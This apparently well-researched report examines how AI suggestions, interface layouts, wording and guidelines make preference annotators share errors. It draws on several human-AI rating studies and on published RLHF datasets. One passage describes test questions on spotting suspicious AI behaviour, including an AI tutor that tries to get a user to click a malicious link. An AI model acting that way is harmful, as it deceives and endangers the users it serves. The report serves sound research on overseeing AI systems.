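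Taking the majority answer of several annotators would catch more spelling errors but fewer rule errors. If five people checked each figure independently and each missed 18% of spelling errors, the majority would miss only 4%. If each missed 69% of rule errors, the majority would miss 82%. A dataset based on the majority's answers would therefore have almost no spelling errors but would contain a consistent misreading of the rules.

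The AI suggestion may not have caused that misreading. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and unaided people might have chosen the same wrong figures. Results for one table suggest that difficulty mattered more than deference. Trusting the AI would have given participants the correct figure for that table, but only 21% accepted it, because recognizing it as correct required knowing about two ways to account for purchased electricity.

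Participants with more favorable views of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, although they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their views came from a separate survey that 1,230 of the participants had answered a week earlier. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain both the attitudes and the accuracy.

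The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views of AI. If that is typical of crowd workers, a developer who hires them without asking their views on AI will get a group inclined to accept the same wrong suggestions. A shared attitude can cause errors across annotators, as a shared guideline or interface can, but only when they see AI suggestions.

Participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The American coders who had to retype a death record only if they changed it had a similar incentive to accept what they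 were shown. Annotators would too if they had to explain their preferences only when they disagreed with an AI.

The other two manipulations had no meaningful effect. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three correct ones. The bonus did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed too hard to earn, or that people were already trying hard and the task was difficult. They also note that ten tables may be too few to reveal fatigue or changes in trust.

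### Combining human and AI judgments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people who worked unaided with people who saw different parts of an AI's output. Participants judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. They were recruited through Prolific and had no special training. The reference answer for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters.

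Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
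| Majority of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, but unaided majority when AI confidence is 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| AI, but majority of raters who see its evidence when AI confidence is 62% or lower | 91.3% |

The last two methods give people the sentences that are hardest for the AI. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters. People therefore improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. In the fourth row, the raters saw nothing from the AI, so its errors could not influence theirs.

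The unaided majority gained surprisingly little over a single rater. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 89.8% of the time. Even three such raters would reach 84.5%. Shared error could explain why the actual majority reached only 80.6%, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The number of raters varied between sentences, with an average of 5.5.
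- Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate". With four independent raters, this rule would make the majority right on 95% of inaccurate sentences but only 74% of accurate ones. If most sentences were accurate, the rule could explain a large part of the shortfall.
- Some sentences may mislead most raters, which would lower the majority's accuracy even if nobody influenced anyone else.
- The reference answers also came from people and may contain mistakes.
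- In an appendix, Jain and colleagues give the unaided majority's accuracy as 84.7%, which is almost exactly what three independent raters would achieve.

Whatever its size, the shortfall has nothing to do with AI suggestions, because these raters saw none.

### Evidence without a verdict

To test the effect of AI assistance, Jain and colleagues divided a second wave of raters into ten groups. One group worked unaided, eight each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences with low AI confidence.

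| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Calculated majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 80% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 86% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 75% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. The last column assumes that raters err independently of one another, given whether the AI was right about the sentence. In the first wave, majority votes of unaided raters were 71.3% accurate, which is lower than this column predicts, so the column is more useful for comparing rows than for predicting accuracy.

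Evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the sources could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without the AI's selected quotes made almost no difference.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. On average, these effects nearly canceled, and the small remaining gain could be due to chance. They would not cancel in a majority vote, because raters were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. In the calculation, seeing the verdict makes individual raters slightly more accurate than unaided raters but lowers the accuracy of their majority vote from 80% to 75%.

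The same figures allow an estimate of how much the verdict correlates raters' errors. For unaided raters, the correlation due to the AI being right or wrong is about 0.01, which makes five raters equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. For raters shown evidence, it is about 0.03, and five are equivalent to 4.5. For raters shown reasoning and verdicts, it rises to about 0.19, and five are equivalent to 2.8. These effective numbers are upper limits because raters can also share other errors.

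In the worked example with five raters, each rater follows the suggestion half the time, whether it is right or wrong. By the same arithmetic, Jain and colleagues' raters followed about half of the right verdicts and about a quarter of the wrong ones. They could sometimes recognize a wrong verdict, probably because they could see its evidence and do their own research, but they still did worse with a wrong verdict than with none.

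This happened even though the interface told raters that the AI's output could be misleading and labeled its verdict as a prediction that might be wrong. Showing the AI's confidence, which was low on all 280 sentences, did not help either. Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. These results are discouraging for Schroeder and colleagues' suggestion that information about a model's confidence might make annotators less likely to converge on its answers.

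Showing raters opposing arguments avoided the harm but also removed the benefit. Raters who saw two AI outputs with opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The AI's training had also not prepared it to argue both sides, so a better debate might help raters more.

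Money also made little difference in Jain and colleagues' study. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, which was much more generous than Beck and colleagues' offer. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without assistance, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. All forms of assistance slowed raters, especially search results, which gave them more to read.

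### Practice changes the result

As the raters gained experience, evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. In a third wave drawn from the same pool, single unaided raters were 82.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences with low AI confidence, they were 74.1% accurate, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, now did significantly worse than unaided raters, at 70.0%.

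Theory would predict this, because an AI that is right on 60.5% of these sentences is less useful to an annotator who is right on 74% of them than to one who is right on 67%. A developer who tests an interface on new annotators may therefore keep using it after it has started to do harm.

Practice may also have raised the best result, the combined accuracy of 91.3%. The raters who saw evidence took part after the second wave, and many could have done the task before. The 89.3% figure came from unaided raters in the first wave. When Jain and colleagues later tested practiced raters, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Much of the apparent benefit of evidence may therefore have come from experience. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which could make all the combined figures slightly too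 high.

### Harder and more varied questions

A follow-up project directed by Jain, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found even smaller gains. The project assembled 1,886 questions with known answers. Some tested reading comprehension, logic or graduate-level science, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and more than 400 people on Prolific answered unaided.

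Xu and colleagues set aside one source that was too easy for the AI. On the remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance in this study. Such routing worked for Jain and colleagues because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but on the questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

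Xu and colleagues also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had answered correctly, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

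People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. It does not count as overreliance under the stricter standard that Jain and colleagues used, because people did no worse than they would have alone. A second suggestion may have given people an alternative when the first was wrong. But Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

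More worryingly, taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5% among people who saw the AI's suggestions, whereas it raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% among unaided people. This is what one would expect if the suggestions led people to make the same mistakes, but with 122 questions, chance could also have produced some of the difference. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so the usual formulas for a majority of two-way votes do not apply.

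Another form of assistance produced a much clearer shared error. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, had people answer those it was unsure about, and then combined all the answers into a final one. On the 17 low-confidence questions about deception, the majority answer was right nine times without assistance and wrong all 17 times with it. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behavior, so people could not correct the omission however carefully they answered.

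### Suggestions on preference pairs

Comparing two answers, one of which contains a checkable mistake, is similar to Jain and colleagues' task. If the answers give different dates, for example, seeing a source with the right date would probably help the annotator. If the interface also shows which answer the AI judges better, the annotator may accept that judgment even when the AI has misread the source. The benefit of seeing the source is likely to be largest for new annotators and to shrink as they learn the task.

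AI critiques, which describe an answer's flaws without choosing a winner, are harder to classify. Raters who saw Jain and colleagues' AI explain its reasoning without giving a verdict gained little overall. When the AI was wrong, they did slightly worse than unaided raters, but the difference could be due to chance. An annotator can check a critique that quotes a false sentence, but calling an answer "unhelpful" is close to giving a verdict. A critique can also draw every annotator's attention to the same minor flaw and away from a serious one, as the gardening questions did.

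If two answers differ only in tone or detail, the task is closer to the one Schroeder and colleagues used. An AI suggestion may have more influence on these pairs, as with earlier labels from other people, and there would be no reference answer to reveal the harm. A developer who used the resulting labels to test the same AI as a rater would repeat the circular evaluation that raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.79. The AI would seem to have learned what people prefer because the annotators had partly adopted its preferences.

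## Experiments on interfaces and written guidelines

The screen layout, question wording and written guidelines usually stay the same for a whole project, unlike AI suggestions, which change from one pair to the next. These fixed elements can bias all annotators in the same direction, even when they work alone and see no suggested labels.

For example, a layout might make people lean toward the answer on the right. Annotators who would otherwise be correct on 70% of pairs might then be correct 80% of the time when the better answer is on the right, and 60% when it is on the left. Their average accuracy is still 70%. But if five annotators see the answers in the same order, their majority is correct 81.2% of the time instead of 83.7%. On a pair that would otherwise be a toss-up, the majority picks the right-hand answer 68% of the time.

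If the interface shuffles the order of the answers separately for each annotator, the majority's accuracy returns to 83.7%, because the same bias toward one side now produces independent errors. Shuffling does not help if the interface or the guidelines make people favor long or confident answers, because an answer is just as long and confident on either side of the screen.

### The order of answers

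Position can strongly affect which option people choose when the options are otherwise identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The effect of position is probably much smaller for answers that differ in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that annotators preferred the second answer on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. They suggest that people may favor what they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness scores annotators gave each answer show a similar gap, but position could have affected those scores too. Showing the same pairs in both orders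 would separate the two explanations.

### One screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment on layout. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that involved judging whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples, and three people labeled each tweet in each version.

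| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

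The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points across layouts, and the share of offensive language labels by 7.4. A developer who used only one layout would not see this variation. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common choice because it needs the fewest clicks.

The majority labels from different layouts often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement is noise, since two groups of three people using the same layout would also disagree about difficult tweets. The results for offensive language are better evidence of a layout effect, because labels from the single screen agreed less with labels from the other layouts (alpha of 0.63 to 0.66) than those layouts' labels agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.74).

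These results don't show which layout is best, because Kern and colleagues did not treat any set of labels as the truth. An extra hate speech label could be a mistake or a correct label that people using another layout missed.

### Ratings and rankings

Developers can ask annotators to score each answer or to choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers. They converted the 1-to-7 scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The two formats gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

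Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between people could also explain many of the mismatches. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority of three others who used the same format, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement between scores and choices was 63.1% by the same rule. The comparison is rough, but changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the person.

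A second experiment offers weak evidence that the format can also favor one kind of answer. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people made direct choices, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. Random error would not favor the model trained on the evaluators' format, but the last two figures are too close to show that the ranking reversed.

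An answer's score also depends on the other answers shown alongside it. In listening tests for *SAM Audio* (2025), which isolates sounds in recordings, outputs scored lower when presented with a better one. All annotators who hear the same combination are exposed to this influence.

Direct comparison has an advantage over rating because people use scales differently. In the aesthetic judgments that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyzes, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) argues that comparisons remove such differences in personal thresholds. Annotators in the aesthetic study agreed more when they compared items directly. A common format can therefore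 raise agreement for a good reason, by removing differences unrelated to the items.

### Whether to allow ties

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make annotators look harder for differences instead of avoiding a choice. Opposing votes still averaged out to about zero on 22% of tasks, and the team excluded those tasks from training.

People use a tie button most when the choice is close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The paper also found that discarding ties makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are. Without the button, visitors would have to choose one answer, and a slight shared preference for one position or style could decide the label.

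Allowing ties also has drawbacks. Annotators' tie rates in the aesthetic study ranged from 0% to 25.7%, so a tie option brings back some of the differences in personal thresholds that comparisons are supposed to remove. In a simulation, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) counted each tie as half a vote for each side, which made the estimates more precise but less accurate.

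A more flexible format can also raise agreement while losing information. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared free-choice and forced-choice formats for labeling how parts of a text relate, such as whether one states the result of the other. People agreed more in the free-choice format, but they converged on common labels. Half of the categories in the combined forced-choice labels were missing from the combined free-choice labels.

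### The wording of the question

Survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording affect answers. Kern and colleagues give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, which suggests that wording affects judgments of tone more than judgments of accuracy.

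*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how wording affected people's choices between two paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Sometimes one path earned more points within the clip, while the other made better progress toward the destination. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so any effect of wording would come from how people applied them.

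One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question caused a small but statistically significant shift toward the path with more points. The third had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people, and the statistical test compared individual labels instead of people, so one or two people with unusual habits could have influenced the result.

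In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They kept the question about decision-making and replaced the one about immediate outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and the new one significantly moved people toward the standard that the decision-making question was meant to encourage. Developers may therefore find it hard to predict the effect of a new wording.

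Two stronger interventions had clearer effects. When the interface displayed a score for each path, people's choices followed that score more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. Each of these groups had about 40 people. Teaching people to calculate a score also worked, but only one of the two scoring methods carried over to a different game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use such methods to make people's choices better fit the formula used in training. But if the displayed score or the lesson were wrong, everyone would learn the same mistake.

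### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether people notice when an interface misreports their choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After some choices, they saw the selected answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

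People failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 trials, or 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. In one example, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The participants had not completely forgotten their choices. In 34.5% of swap trials, the justification matched the answer they had originally selected, even though they did not report the swap. It matched the substituted answer in 21%, and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. Wu relied largely on AI raters to sort the justifications, so these percentages are less certain than the number of unreported swaps. Some participants who said nothing during the task also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

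The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they did not make, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that a label is correct or firmly held. It does not show how often people would change their labels, because the interface recorded each choice before the swap and nobody judged the same pair again. Someone who would choose the same answer every time could still fail to notice that the next page showed the other one as their choice. Testing stability directly would require having people repeat the comparison later, without reminding them of their first choice.

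The study also did not measure correlation between annotators. Even if their labels were unstable, the resulting errors might be independent, as they would be if each annotator tossed a coin. Weakly held preferences lead to shared error only if something, such as the layout or a guideline, tips many people the same way. Wu argues that the context in which people answer shapes preference labels systematically, but this part of the study tested only whether people noticed the swaps. (Wu's experiments with reward models address a different question, the effect of reversed labels on training.)

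### Rules and opinions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive instructions. Annotators with prescriptive instructions apply a rule, whatever they personally think of it, while those with descriptive instructions give their own opinions. In an experiment on hate speech, annotators with detailed prescriptive guidelines agreed with each other far more often than those who gave their own opinions.

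Under a prescriptive instruction, the latent truth is the correct application of the rule, and disagreement usually means an annotator made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Under a descriptive instruction, the latent truth is the range of opinion in some population, so disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. The higher agreement in the experiment therefore does not mean prescriptive labels are better. If a developer wants to know what users find offensive, a rule that makes annotators agree may hide differences of opinion.

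Preference labeling often mixes rules with the annotator's own judgment. An instruction to choose the "more helpful" answer sounds like a rule but leaves much of the decision to the annotator. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that instructions often leave the criteria vague, especially for expert annotators, and that developers expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the labels.

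Detailed rules still leave room for judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and asks for health advice. The guidelines call for answers that are accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety, but a full list of possible illnesses may be both accurate and frightening. Annotators who rank the three principles differently will choose different answers, even though they all follow the guidelines. *Discipline and Label* (2024) makes a similar point about Röttger's distinction, arguing that even tightly constrained instructions cannot remove all subjectivity.

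### Examples that annotators imitate

Annotators can copy unintended patterns from a guideline's examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks with test items that crowd workers wrote. The examples in the instructions often had recognizable patterns, such as a particular way of starting a question, and the workers reproduced them in the data. Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias. They also found that it can make models look better than they are, because models have trouble with items that do not follow the patterns.

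This can happen even if workers never see each other's questions. But the study compared existing instructions and datasets instead of randomly assigning workers to different examples, so some of the patterns might have been common anyway. Writing a question also leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two answers does. In preference labeling, annotators might similarly learn to reward length or formatting if the preferred answers in a guideline all happen to be long or use bullet points.

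### What raters believe about the model

Annotators may also share beliefs about the system they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied such beliefs with a simulated self-driving car. Before labeling, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious.

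People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious labels than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

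The final analysis included 46 people per group. Of the 259 participants, 113 did not pass the data filtering and quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Both exclusions came after the videos. The videos might have affected who passed the checks or felt confident, so the groups may have been less comparable than random assignment had made them.

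Which label is better depends partly on what the trained system will be able to do. A fast route along a cliff may be best for a skilled driver but disastrous for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that training usually worked best when the labels assumed roughly the right level of skill. They suggest telling annotators about a system's known limitations. This shared information can improve everyone's labels if it is accurate, but it can mislead everyone at once if it is out of date.

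Knowing that labels will train an AI may also change how people label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgment to teach a system the norms they want it to follow. Telling every annotator what the labels are for could therefore shift their labels, although annotators who want to teach different norms would not all shift in the same direction.

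### The case for shared guidelines

Developers have good reasons to accept some shared influence on annotators. Without guidelines, annotators make more random mistakes and may each answer a different question. Explicit rules are also easier to check than the private standards of hundreds of people, and a developer who finds a mistake in them can correct it in one document.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose annotators without a guideline are independently right about users' preferences on 70% of pairs. A new guideline has a rule that picks the answer users prefer on 85% of pairs, and each annotator applies it correctly 90% of the time.

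| Annotators per pair | Majority right without the guideline | Majority right with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.0% |

The guideline is a clear improvement when each pair has one label, as is typical of preference data. With five labels it hardly matters, and with nine it does harm, because the majority repeats the rule's mistakes. Agreement between two annotators rises from 58% to 82% regardless of the number of labels, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the guideline helps or harms. Even with single labels, the rule carries the same risk as a shared suggestion if its mistakes fall mainly on one kind of pair, such as requests for emotional support.

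### Telling a clearer target from a shared error

A developer can test a guideline by comparing it with an independent standard:

1. Choose a random sample of pairs and decide whose preference or verdict should count. For matters of fact, have experts check the answers. For matters of taste, ask a panel of the intended users which answer they prefer, without showing them the guideline.
2. Randomly assign annotators to work with or without the new guideline, and have several people in each group label every pair. Shuffle the order of the answers for each person.
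3. Find the pairs on which the two groups' majorities differ. Since there are only two answers, exactly one group matches the standard on each of these pairs.
4. Count how often each group matches. If the guideline has made the target clearer, its group should win most of these disagreements. If it has mainly introduced a shared error, its group should lose most of them, even if its members agree with one another more often.

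If the guideline made no difference, 100 such disagreements would split 60 to 40 or wider only about 6% of the time. In the example with five annotators, the groups' majorities would differ on about 27% of pairs, so the developer would need roughly 370 pairs to find 100 disagreements. The group with the guideline would win about 51% of them, which would show that the large rise in agreement had brought almost no gain in the majority's accuracy.

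The developer should also count the results separately for different kinds of pairs, because a guideline that helps with factual questions and does harm elsewhere can still produce an even split overall. The same method works for testing a new layout or a new question put to annotators. The standard must come from people who have not seen the version under test, because those who have may make the same errors it causes.

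Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people the same question at different times and in different words, which can expose careless answers and unstable preferences. But they point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass these checks. If a guideline teaches all annotators that interpretation, they will all pass.

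## What published preference datasets and rating panels show

Published datasets could show how much annotators' labels depend on one another in ordinary labeling, without the influences that researchers introduce in experiments. This requires that several people labeled the same pairs and that the developer kept each person's label, and few datasets meet both conditions. The most direct measurements of correlated errors come from panels of AI raters, which can label every item and leave a complete record.

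### How documented projects collect labels

OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and usually only one of them labeled each comparison. Newer public datasets draw on larger groups. *Diverging Preferences* reports that HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 US-based workers from Scale AI, who labeled an average of 75 examples each, and that MultiPref used 189 people from Prolific, who labeled an average of 225 each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made a median of 67 comparisons each.

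Adding annotators reduces the damage one careless person can do, but influences they all share can still affect the ratings. All the annotators for Community Alignment came through the same labeling platform and read instructions to discuss their values with the model. The instructions also said that the project relied on people's "genuine opinions", which may discourage annotators from guessing what the developer wants to hear.

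Labeling practice can vary even within one project. In *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion recognition contest, one task is to predict which of two descriptions of a video people prefer. One training set has 574 majority labels, and another has 2,096 labels from single annotators. For the test set, the organizers hired five annotators who had passed a qualification test, had three of them label each of 1,000 examples, and kept only the 380 or so on which the three reached a consensus.

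Keeping only the pairs that all annotators agree on works well if the annotators err independently. Three annotators who work alone and are each right 70% of the time agree on 37% of pairs, and they are right on 93% of those. If they follow the shared suggestion from the worked example half the time, they agree on 53% of pairs but are right on only 84% of those. Agreement on the published pairs is 100% in both cases, so readers cannot use it to tell whether the annotators worked independently.

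Dataset descriptions often call annotators independent, meaning they worked separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses the word this way for a dataset in which three to five people rated each response. Working separately prevents herding if the interface hides other people's labels, but it does not remove the influence of a shared guideline.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should use what it knows about a user's preferences, describes its checks in more detail. The annotators who checked it used sheets that hid the original labels and all automated judgments and shuffled the situations and answer options. Statistical agencies adopted this method, known as independent verification.

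### What the agreement figures can mean

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors, who had taken a screening test, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. These figures are no evidence that screening led people to make the same mistakes, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, compared people with AI raters on 300 examples. Agreement was nearly 80% between people and over 90% between AI raters. The table lists these figures with others. Its inferred accuracy figures are based on the assumption that there are two equally common answers and that annotators are equally skilled.

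| Labels | Agreement | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's contractors | 72.6% | They are 84% accurate if they err independently, and less accurate if they share errors |
| People, 300 generated examples | Nearly 80% | They are up to 89% accurate, under the same condition |
| AI raters, the same examples | Over 90% | They are about 95% accurate, or they repeat one another's mistakes |
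| HelpSteer2, three to five people per pair | Weighted kappa of 0.389 | Tastes differ, some people make mistakes, or both |
| MultiPref, four people per pair | Weighted kappa of 0.268 | The same, with more prompts on sensitive subjects |
| Two people checking 200 pairs for *PairPref* | 99.5%, with a kappa of 0 | Nearly every pair passed, so there was little to disagree about |

*TaP* reports agreement of about 80% to 90% between people and AI raters, and treats this as evidence that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. If everyone erred independently, the table's accuracy figures would imply agreement of about 85% between a person and an AI rater. If the AI raters were only as accurate as the people, and agreed with each other more often because they shared errors, agreement between a person and an AI rater would be about 80%. The reported range is compatible with both explanations.

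The weighted kappas for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref penalize each disagreement by the square of its size. On MultiPref's five-point scale, the penalty is 1 if one annotator calls an answer slightly better and another calls it significantly better, and 16 if they call opposite answers significantly better. MultiPref's prompts include some from a collection on harmful requests, and its annotators compared answers directly, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately. The difference in kappa therefore does not show that MultiPref's annotators were less careful.

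A simple pattern can produce the seemingly paradoxical result in the last row. Suppose one annotator approves all 200 pairs and the other approves 199. They agree on 99.5% of the pairs, the same rate expected if their labels were matched at random, so kappa is (0.995 − 0.995) / (1 − 0.995) = 0. The annotators may not have been guessing, but they never both identified the same faulty pair, so the figures are no evidence that they could.

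### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examined pairs of answers where annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where nobody had a strong preference. Such disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement, and then three researchers classified 50 new pairs from each. The table gives the most common sources. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

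| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual taste. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. An annotator could prefer the short answer without misreading anything. However, the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text instead of asking the annotators, and their own classifications agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

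The finding counts against treating disagreement as random error, but it cannot show how common shared errors are, because shared errors produce agreement. If an invented fact fools all four annotators, a study of disagreements will exclude that pair. Four annotators who work independently and are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong on 0.8% of pairs. If each independently follows a shared suggestion half the time, and that suggestion is also right 70% of the time, the figure rises to 5.4%.

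Annotators can also disagree about individual pairs while the dataset as a whole remains biased in one direction. *Diverging Preferences* notes that annotators often disagree about length, even though earlier research found a general bias toward long answers in RLHF labels.

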